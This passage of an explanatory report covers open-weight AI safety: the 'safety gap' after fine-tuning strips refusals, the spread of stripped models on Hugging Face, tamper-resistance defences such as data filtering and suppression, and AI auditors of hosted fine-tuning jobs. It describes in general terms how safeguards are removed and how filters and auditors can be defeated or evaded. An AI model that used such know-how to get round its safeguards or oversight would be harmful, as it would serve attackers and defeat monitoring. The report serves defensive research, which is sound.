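| Llama, 3 billion | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
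| Llama, 8 billion | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.43 → 0.98 | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
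| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.20 → 0.95 | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

The gap generally grows with model size because larger models know more, but refusals hide this in the released versions. As released, the smallest and largest Llama models look almost equally safe, scoring 0.01 and 0.03. After fine-tuning removes their safeguards, the largest scores about twice as high as the smallest. Its greater knowledge accounts for a little over half of that difference, and its higher compliance after fine-tuning accounts for the rest. A developer that tested only the released versions would have missed almost all of the difference.

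The pattern has exceptions. The gap is smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion-parameter one, but only because the larger model already answered 18% of the dangerous questions before anyone altered it. The smallest Qwen model complied with most requests from the start, and fine-tuning made it less accurate and less compliant. A small safety gap can therefore mean that a model knows little or that its safeguards were poor to begin with.

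The formula also ranks the stripped Qwen model with 7 billion parameters above the stripped Llama model with 405 billion, 0.74 to 0.68, even though the Llama model knows more. It multiplies willingness by knowledge, so a model that knows less can score higher by refusing less. But a person with a difficult question would probably prefer the more knowledgeable model and ask again if it refused.

Dombrowski and colleagues call the product a proxy. They would have preferred to check dangerous answers against experts' answers, but they knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be a security risk. Their method can overestimate the danger if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used in their place. It also can't show whether a person could turn the answers into a weapon. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work,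 they warn that their small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do, which would make the estimates too low.

Fine-tuning lowered the smallest Llama model's quality score on harmless trivia questions from 0.80 to 0.58. The largest Llama's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, so the most capable model also kept the most of its general usefulness. Editing the weights directly did almost no damage to most models, although it failed on the smallest Qwen and the largest Llama.

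These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 suggest that the problem persists. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Stokel-Walker adds that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after the researchers removed its restrictions, and that it built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, and they reported that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Still, because an exploit either works or doesn't, the exploit result is more direct evidence of danger than a multiple-choice score.

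In mid-2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI ran a worst-case test of this kind on gpt-oss that summer, and Thinking Machines later ran one on Inkling.

### Stripped models in circulation

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to make one themselves. The weights are ordinary files, so one person can alter a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then upload the result for others. People who download it need no training data and don't have to understand how the model works.

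*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, traces how models with their safeguards removed spread on Hugging Face. It identifies 3,471 original models of this kind from January 2024 to early March 2026. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original, mostly so that they would run on ordinary hardware. One producer released 192 models, from which other people made about 1,800 copies.

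If Hugging Face deletes an original, these copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites. But three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies, so a hosting site could reduce the supply more by acting against a few distributors than by pursuing more than a thousand producers, most of whom had published only one model.

Stripping a model's safeguards also takes less skill than it used to. According to 10a Labs, it required a working knowledge of the model's internals until late 2025, when a program appeared that could do it with one command. People published about 89 original stripped models a month before then, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

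Other counts differ because researchers define and search for stripped models differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or fewer than 2%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, and the average stripped model had more than 15,000 downloads. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj found 8,608, more than half of them in a format suited to consumer hardware. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026, more than 6,500 models on the site had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Comparing these totals doesn't reveal a trend, since some include repackaged copies and others rely on what uploaders chose to write. The growth within each study is better evidence, and both studies that tracked it found a steep rise.

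Download counts don't show what people do with stripped models, so 10a Labs looked at 1,643 publicly posted programs built on them. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. An AI model sorted the programs and nobody checked its results against human judgement, so the 25% is a rough figure.

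Some users have legitimate reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack on its own systems. The developer of one stripping tool told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards "turns a model into an answering machine", but people who use such a model don't necessarily intend harm. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a stripped model may not have been designed for either purpose.

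Hugging Face has not applied the policy consistently. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still had other models stripped of safeguards on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3, and that other people were offering models explicitly for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that version. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI had acknowledged in August that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

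For a pilot benchmark on terrorism, published in July 2026, testers graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with violence. Two of the models were publicly available stripped versions of open models, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of the replies were full refusals. The testers asked each question once and did not argue with refusals, so they probably underestimated what a persistent user could get from the ordinary models. However, two stripped models are too few to represent thousands. Sokhansanj found that stripped models complied with an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests, which suggests that many people who strip models do it imperfectly.

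### Losing safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even training on harmless data could make a model less safe. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could make it more likely to answer dangerous questions.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the same possibility on newer and larger models. They fine-tuned the Llama and Qwen models on either 50 or 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers. Many of the examples even showed a refusal of a harmful request. The following figures are for the dangerous biology questions:

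| Model | Compliance as released | After 50 safe examples | After 1,000 safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the safe examples weakened refusals as much as the 51 harmful ones, which had raised compliance to 0.73. It is unclear why this happened when the training data contained refusals. Heavy-handed training may be part of the explanation, because the models' answers to harmless questions also got worse. A company that trained more carefully might do less damage. All the examples came from a single collection, so the experiment shows that accidental loss can be severe but not how often it happens in practice.

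Accidentally weakened safeguards could affect many people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, attributes 21% of downloads to models adapted by supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of the desired answers. Another 7% went to models modified two or more times. Someone who weakens a model by accident has no reason to label it as stripped of safeguards, so counts of stripped models probably miss it. That person may then publish the model or build a public service on it, exposing users who assume that the original developer's safety tests still apply. Repeating those tests after fine-tuning would reveal the problem, but downloaders are not required to do this.

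### Whether size protects the largest models

The most capable open models are enormous, which may limit how many people can afford to remove their safeguards or run them. Only one person has to pay for the removal, while every user has to pay to run the model.

Modification is the weaker barrier. The Safety Gap Toolkit could not fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama on a single machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Dombrowski and colleagues then wrote separate code that stored the weights in a compressed form, which let them do it on the same machine. They needed more expertise because of the model's size, but not a data centre. In July 2026 Vadym Hadetskyi and colleagues reported experiments in removing refusals from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. By 11 November, about a week after Moonshot published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi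 K3.1 Pro, Stokel-Walker had found someone advertising an unrestricted version. The advertisement alone does not prove that the version works, but it suggests that size deters people only briefly.

The cost of running a model is a more serious obstacle, since one as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro does not fit on a home computer. People who strip models mostly choose smaller ones. In the data from 10a Labs, 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. For now, the typical user of a stripped model has one that is much less capable than frontier models.

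That is less reassuring if a smaller model is capable enough for an attacker's task. On the biology test, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had an accuracy of 0.81, only four points below a Llama model nearly thirteen times its size. Multiple-choice questions may understate the difference in skill, especially for work with many steps, such as a cyberattack.

Users can also avoid the cost of hardware by paying someone else to run the model. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a stripped model with 24 billion parameters and sells access to it for $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A similar service for a frontier model would need expensive machines but could spread the cost over thousands of customers. They would give up some privacy, because the company could keep logs that a court might obtain. Anyone who wants both the most capable stripped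 model and complete secrecy still has to pay for the machines.

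## Whether weights can be released that resist removal

With enough fine-tuning on enough data, people can undo the safeguards in any published model. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make this harder. Refusal training makes it only slightly harder, because it leaves the model's knowledge in place. Researchers have had more success by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment, this safeguard lasted more than ten times as long under attack as the alternatives, although the computing needed to reverse it would probably cost less than $100.

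### How researchers measure resistance

Tamper resistance is how much data, computing and skill it takes to undo a safeguard in released weights. To measure it, researchers act as the attacker. They train one model with the safeguard and an otherwise identical model without it, then fine-tune the protected model on the subject that the safeguard covers. They test it at intervals until it does as well as the unprotected model:

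tamper resistance = the least fine-tuning after which the protected model matches the unprotected one

Researchers can measure the amount of fine-tuning in steps (one step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text), tokens or dollars of computing. Most use a fairly harmless subject as a stand-in for the dangerous one. They also check whether the safeguard made the model worse at other things, and whether the attack did, since an attacker gains little from a model that answers every question but no longer makes sense.

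### Three kinds of defence

One approach is to train the finished model to withstand later fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such methods. It classes twelve as "anchoring" defences, which aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. In a common version, the developer repeatedly simulates a short attack on its own model, sees how far the refusals weaken, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack does less damage. The other three are "self-destruction" defences, which tie harmful behaviour to general ability, so that training the model to be harmful should leave it too damaged to use.

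Unlearning targets what the model knows. After ordinary training, the developer trains the model a little more so that it performs badly on a chosen subject. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of dangerous text towards a random pattern while keeping its representation of other text steady. Circuit breaking, a related method, scrambles the model's internal activity when the subject comes up.

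In data filtering, the developer searches the training data for documents on the dangerous subject and removes them before training begins.

Filtering lasts longest because a model that never read about a subject has to learn it from documents that the attacker supplies. A model that has "unlearned" the subject still holds much of what it learned, and fine-tuning only has to make that knowledge usable again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both kinds of model on harmless text unrelated to biology. The models that had gone through circuit breaking soon recovered their knowledge of biology, which they can't have got from the new text, but the filtered models did not improve.

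*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led this work, concludes that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people use the model through an interface the developer monitors.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in how much biology the researchers had filtered out. The filter had two stages:

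1. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look, and went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous subject. The researchers had trained it on examples that included documents labelled by experts.

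The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, or 8.4% of the main training data. Even the full two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model.

The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the prompt did not list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They performed as well as the unfiltered model on general tests outside biology.

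The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as the models with post-training defences. In earlier studies, several hundred steps or fewer had usually been enough to undo such defences.

In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is too strong as a general claim, because the attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and the paper acknowledges that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates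 that a single attack of this length takes about ten hours on one high-end processor, or around $50, and that reversing the filter costs less than $100.

That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues think finding these may be the harder part. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require expertise that few people have. This is a reasonable argument, but nobody knows how good the documents have to be for the attack to work. Only one group has to succeed, because it can then publish the altered weights for others to use.

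Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for harms that depend on a model's knowledge than for those that depend on its tendencies. A model can learn the steps of a laboratory procedure only from the few documents that describe them, but it needs no special facts to produce abuse or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering could help against biological weapons but would do little about harassment or simple fraud.

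The record on larger models is mixed too. Casper and colleagues mention a test in which filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suggest that the details of the filter matter a lot, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them precisely.

### Training a model away from a subject

A filter can only remove the documents it recognises, and a model may still pick up parts of a subject from the rest. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a way to counteract this, using medicine as the stand-in subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text, and then used the most medical part of the removed text to train the model in the opposite direction.

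In ordinary training, each step adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word. The size of its prediction error is called the loss, and the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. After every 50 ordinary steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form:

ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss on the remaining text

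suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

Here η sets the size of an ordinary step, and c sets how much stronger the suppression is. The value of c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took. The last column uses unrounded figures.

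| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering individual words | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

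Unlearning added little to filtering at any model size. Suppression used no more medical text but added a lot, and its advantage grew as models got larger. This is probably because the model developed its other abilities during suppression, instead of learning medicine first and then being trained superficially to hide it. Suppression's side effects were modest. The largest suppressed model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered one, though it did somewhat worse on biology questions than a model with filtering alone.

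However, the attack was still small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the largest model's training text. Every model in the experiment eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. The largest was also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 2,700 times as many parameters, and the trend may not continue that far.

The attack overcame the filtered models here after about 100,000 tokens, whereas those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted for hundreds of millions. The two experiments used different criteria for a successful attack, which probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs specific facts to answer questions about them. Glarou and Jaggi's results fit this explanation. Their largest suppressed model caught up with the one with filtering alone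 at predicting papers long before the attack ended, but was still behind on medical test questions at the end.

### Protein models

Some of the models that matter most for biological risk are trained on biological data rather than ordinary language. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the weights. As a safeguard, two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were trained without data on many viruses.

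Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how well this safeguard lasts. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

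The protection was uneven across virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the decline in the largest filtered model's ability to predict viral sequences. In the test on mutations, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline. A developer that reported only the average would make the filter's effect look much broader than it was.

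Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, at least threefold from the 650-million-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter one. The fine-tuning also made the models very slightly worse at other proteins.

This result makes it less likely that a shortage of data will hold attackers back. A shortage may still slow them when they need written expertise, which someone has to find, check and organise. But protein sequences are already in scientific databases in a standard format, so an attacker who wants to undo the filtering has much less preparation to do.

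### How the attacker's budget decides the result

A defence that survives a short attack may fail in a longer one, so whether it appears to work can depend on the length of the test. For the largest models in *DETER*, every method would pass a test that stopped each attack at 50,000 tokens. Only suppression would pass at 1 million tokens, and no method would pass at 3 million.

Zloczower and colleagues examined this problem in defences that developers apply to a finished model. Earlier evaluations had usually fixed the length of the attack in advance. The researchers applied six defences to four open-weight models, then let an ordinary fine-tuning attack keep running while they tracked each model's harmfulness and capability. In all 72 attacks on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and in some cases it was almost as harmful as a model with no defence.

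Some defences held up better than others. One kept harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable, as a self-destruction defence intends. But most of the defences only delayed the attacker. Zloczower and colleagues trace this to a shared weakness in the designs. Each developer prepares for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated run, but cannot enforce that limit once the weights are public.

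One response is to prepare for stronger attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper mainly from Tsinghua University, proposes simulating much longer attacks during defensive training. Simulating a new attack at every training step would take too much computation, so the method reuses each one for many steps. On the paper's main benchmarks, attacks succeeded less than half as often as they did against the next-best defence. But the protection depended heavily on the attacker's choice of data. On a standard test, the model complied with fewer than a fifth of the requests after fine-tuning on one set of harmful examples, but with more than two-thirds after fine-tuning on another, almost as many as a model with only ordinary safety training.

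Preparing for longer attacks can't fully solve the problem, because the developer has to decide before release how long an attack to prepare for, and an attacker can then run a longer one. Extending an attack usually takes few additional resources. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run more.

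A more useful test would therefore report how harm and capability change as the attack gets longer, and would continue until the safeguard fails. It would also measure the attack's difficulty by what actually limits attackers. Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but an attack of that length costs roughly $50. If getting the documents is the hard part, evaluators should estimate what they would cost.

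### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing hacking data

Moonshot AI tried removing some of the training data for one of the most capable open-weight models and published a comparison of the results. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed during development that the model was steadily getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and to a set of security exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

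The company then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. For each task, the model received a finished program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version without cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Constantin adds that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%.

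Removing the data therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but the model still scored nearly 48 points higher than its predecessor. Without the removal it would have gained about 57 points, so the removal prevented roughly a sixth of the improvement. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. This is a real reduction in capability, but a model that can exploit four out of five known flaws is still a capable hacking tool.

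General coding ability probably accounts for much of what remained. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program will handle unusual input, test an idea and revise it when it fails. Fixing ordinary bugs uses the same skills. Knowledge of biological threats is concentrated in a small set of documents that a filter can find, but hacking skills are spread through the same data that makes a model good at programming. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an area where it is unclear whether filtering can separate the harmful capability from the useful one.

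A second possible explanation is that the new model drew on security knowledge inherited from Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts affected only later training. This makes the case a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*, in which the researchers filtered from the beginning. K3's low score suggests that its knowledge was not enough to make K3 a strong hacker, but better general skills may have let the new model use that knowledge. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to train a model of this size from the start without security material.

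Outside tests confirm that the released model is strong. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that AISI and its American counterpart assessed K3 in July 2026. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, though neither completed the hardest range.

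Moonshot said it aimed to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's result is roughly consistent with this, since K3.1 Pro only matched a model several months older. But this limit is relative, so the hacking ability it permits rises whenever closed models improve. A hospital with unpatched software faces what attackers can do now, regardless of which company's model reached that level first.

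Tamper resistance matters little in this case, because fully reversing Moonshot's cuts would raise the score on the company's test from 81% back to about 90.5%. A filter that is hard to undo is valuable only if it removed most of the dangerous capability.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt even if it didn't learn that information in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of research papers about the filtered subject. The questions were designed to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who could see the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the researchers included the abstract in the prompt.

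This matters more now that many AI systems can search the web. A filtered model with a search tool may be able to look up much of what its developer left out. Filtering therefore protects most where the information is hard to find or where a person would not know what to look for. It protects less where a clear account is already online, although the person could also have read that account without the model.

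Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when given the answer, and they resisted the other attacks better than models with either defence alone. However, none of the combinations worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, which anyone who has the weights can do.

### What defenders lose

Everyone who downloads a model gets the same weights, so filtering its training data affects vaccine researchers along with everyone else. Removing data on viral proteins, for instance, makes the model less useful to scientists who study how a virus might mutate, as much as to anyone who wants to make it more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much rather than too little, and many of the documents they left out were harmless.

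Cybersecurity has the same difficulty. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. But those teams need a model that can recognise a flaw and judge whether someone could exploit it, and the company's cuts were meant to weaken closely related skills. Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open model when commercial ones refused to analyse malicious code. A model that accepted the request but lacked the skills to do the analysis would not have helped them.

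Modular training, which confines dangerous knowledge to removable parts of a model, could reduce this cost. Maiwald and colleagues point out that it can produce two models. The developer can publish the version without the dangerous knowledge and offer the full version to vetted users.

Defenders would then need the developer's approval to use the version most useful to them, and could use it only through the developer's interface. The public version could also still be fine-tuned, so someone with the right documents could try to teach it the missing subject, as researchers have done with filtered models.

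## Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt a model to their own data, one of the main benefits of open weights, while the provider keeps the weights. The training can weaken refusals, as it can in a downloaded model. The provider can monitor every stage and stop the job, but this helps only if it can recognise that the job is harmful.

### What the provider can check

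| Stage | What the provider can check or control | If the customer may download the result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Identity, organisation and intended use | Remains, but only before the download |
| Uploaded data | Whether examples are harmful | Remains, but not for data used in later training elsewhere |
| Training run | Method, settings and any added safety examples | Remains, but the customer can train the model further elsewhere |
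| Resulting model | How its answers differ from the original model's | Remains, but only before the download |
| Later use | Requests, answers and whether to suspend the customer | Disappears |

Checks on customers usually depend on the contract. Companies that use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, must cooperate with reasonable requests from Anthropic to verify who they are and how they use the model, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

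The provider also decides how much of the training the customer controls. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer chooses how many times the model goes through the data, how large each adjustment is, and how many weights the training can change, while Google runs the rest. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) mentions other measures researchers have proposed, such as mixing safety examples into the training data or leaving out suspicious examples.

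Once a customer downloads a tuned model, the provider can no longer monitor its use. If the provider later discovers a new kind of attack, it can test every tuned model it still hosts, but not the downloaded copies.

### An auditor that compares two models

Harmful fine-tuning can pass basic data screening, so the provider also needs to check how training changed the model. Egler and colleagues, who included researchers at Anthropic and Thinking Machines, built an AI agent to do this by giving Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, tools for investigating a training job. The agent could read the data, query the original and fine-tuned models, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the test to possible problems it found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

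The researchers tested the auditor on eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless fine-tuned models. They ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, more than 1,400 in total. When the auditor had all the tools and a score of 9 or higher counted as a flag, it flagged attacks in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%) and harmless models in one of 100 (1%).

The table shows how the detection rate depended on the tools and on how many false alarms the researchers allowed.

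| What the auditor could do | Caught with no false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus run an adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus get a summary of all the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
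| All of these, plus write and run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test did poorly because some of the altered models still looked fairly safe when the auditor asked them ordinary harmful questions. Adapting the test made the biggest difference, because the auditor could work out from the data what an attacker might be trying to do, then check whether the tuned model did it and the original did not.

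The false-alarm figures are much less certain than the detection figures. A single harmless audit determines the 1% rate, and one case in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The audits also covered only five harmless models, while real customers train models for thousands of purposes. When the auditor could not run code (fifth row), it caught only 4.2% of attacks at the 1% setting but almost as many as before at the 5% setting. A few high scores for harmless models could cause a swing that large.

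Some of these false alarms pointed to real problems. One of the harmless models, tuned on Kashmiri, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Earlier experiments also showed that harmless training can accidentally weaken safeguards. A provider would want to know about such a model, but should help the customer repair it instead of closing the account. If this result is typical, people adapting models to less-resourced languages may face more false alarms than other customers.

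The 56.2% may understate what a provider could achieve. Egler and colleagues made all the altered models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and chose attacks that got past existing defences. A provider's ordinary checks would presumably stop some cruder attempts before an auditor saw them. The audits were also short, at around 20 steps, and used Sonnet 4 because Anthropic's safeguards made its stronger model, Opus 4, refuse to handle some of the material. A provider auditing its own service could exempt its auditor from such safeguards.

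But attackers would adapt too. The researchers tried and failed to mislead the auditor, but they expect a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They conclude that attackers can still often evade the system and that it needs more work before a provider relies on it.

In a second version, ten auditors examined each job and an eleventh reviewed their findings. With access only to the data and the two models, this group caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same access. This design is probably more promising, because a provider with many honest customers has to keep false alarms extremely rare. However, it requires about ten times as much auditing per job.

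### Few attackers among many customers

False alarms matter so much because nearly all customers are honest. OpenAI reported that after it opened self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023, thousands of organisations used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. Suppose that customers submit 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are malicious. This proportion is an assumption for the sake of the example. If the auditor performs as it did in the study:

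attacks caught = 100 × 0.562 ≈ 56

harmless jobs flagged = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

share of flags that are correct = 56 ÷ (56 + 999) ≈ 5%

About 19 of every 20 flagged customers would have done nothing wrong, and 44 attacks would still get through. If the provider accepted a 5% false alarm rate, it would catch slightly more attacks (60) but wrongly flag 4,995 jobs, and only about 1% of flags would be correct.

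A provider can't reasonably ban people on such weak evidence, but it can ask staff to review the flagged jobs. At an hour each, 1,055 jobs would take one person about 26 weeks, which is a small amount of work for a service of this size. The auditor's reports would help, since for many of the attacks it could explain what the attacker was trying to do. But honest customers would have to wait for a decision, and might object to strangers reading their training data. Human review also wouldn't catch the 44 missed attacks, because the auditor would never send them to a reviewer.

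Identity checks can reduce the number of attackers who get that far. Suppose they keep out 90 of the 100 attackers and hardly any honest customers. The auditor would then catch about 6 of the remaining 10 and miss about 4, instead of missing 44. It would still flag about 1,000 harmless jobs, so the share of correct flags would fall from about 5% to 0.6%. The auditor would look worse even though the service would be much safer. Providers should therefore judge the whole system by how many attacks succeed and how many honest customers it obstructs. An attacker may still get past identity checks by stealing a legitimate company's account or working for that company.

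A provider that keeps the weights can also monitor how the fine-tuned model is used, which gives it another chance to catch attacks that the auditor missed. Egler and colleagues did not test auditing and monitoring together.

### The end of OpenAI's self-serve service

OpenAI is now closing the service that the researchers used. According to its published timeline, on 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped taking training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs.

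Models that customers have already tuned will work until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. For many customers that will be on 14 January 2027, when GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both shut down. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of that month will have about a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that its newer models are much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it therefore sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. OpenAI gave no safety reason in the quoted passages or the published timeline. The difficulty of protecting fine-tuning services is not by itself evidence that OpenAI closed this one for safety. One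 developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that the company was short of computing power.

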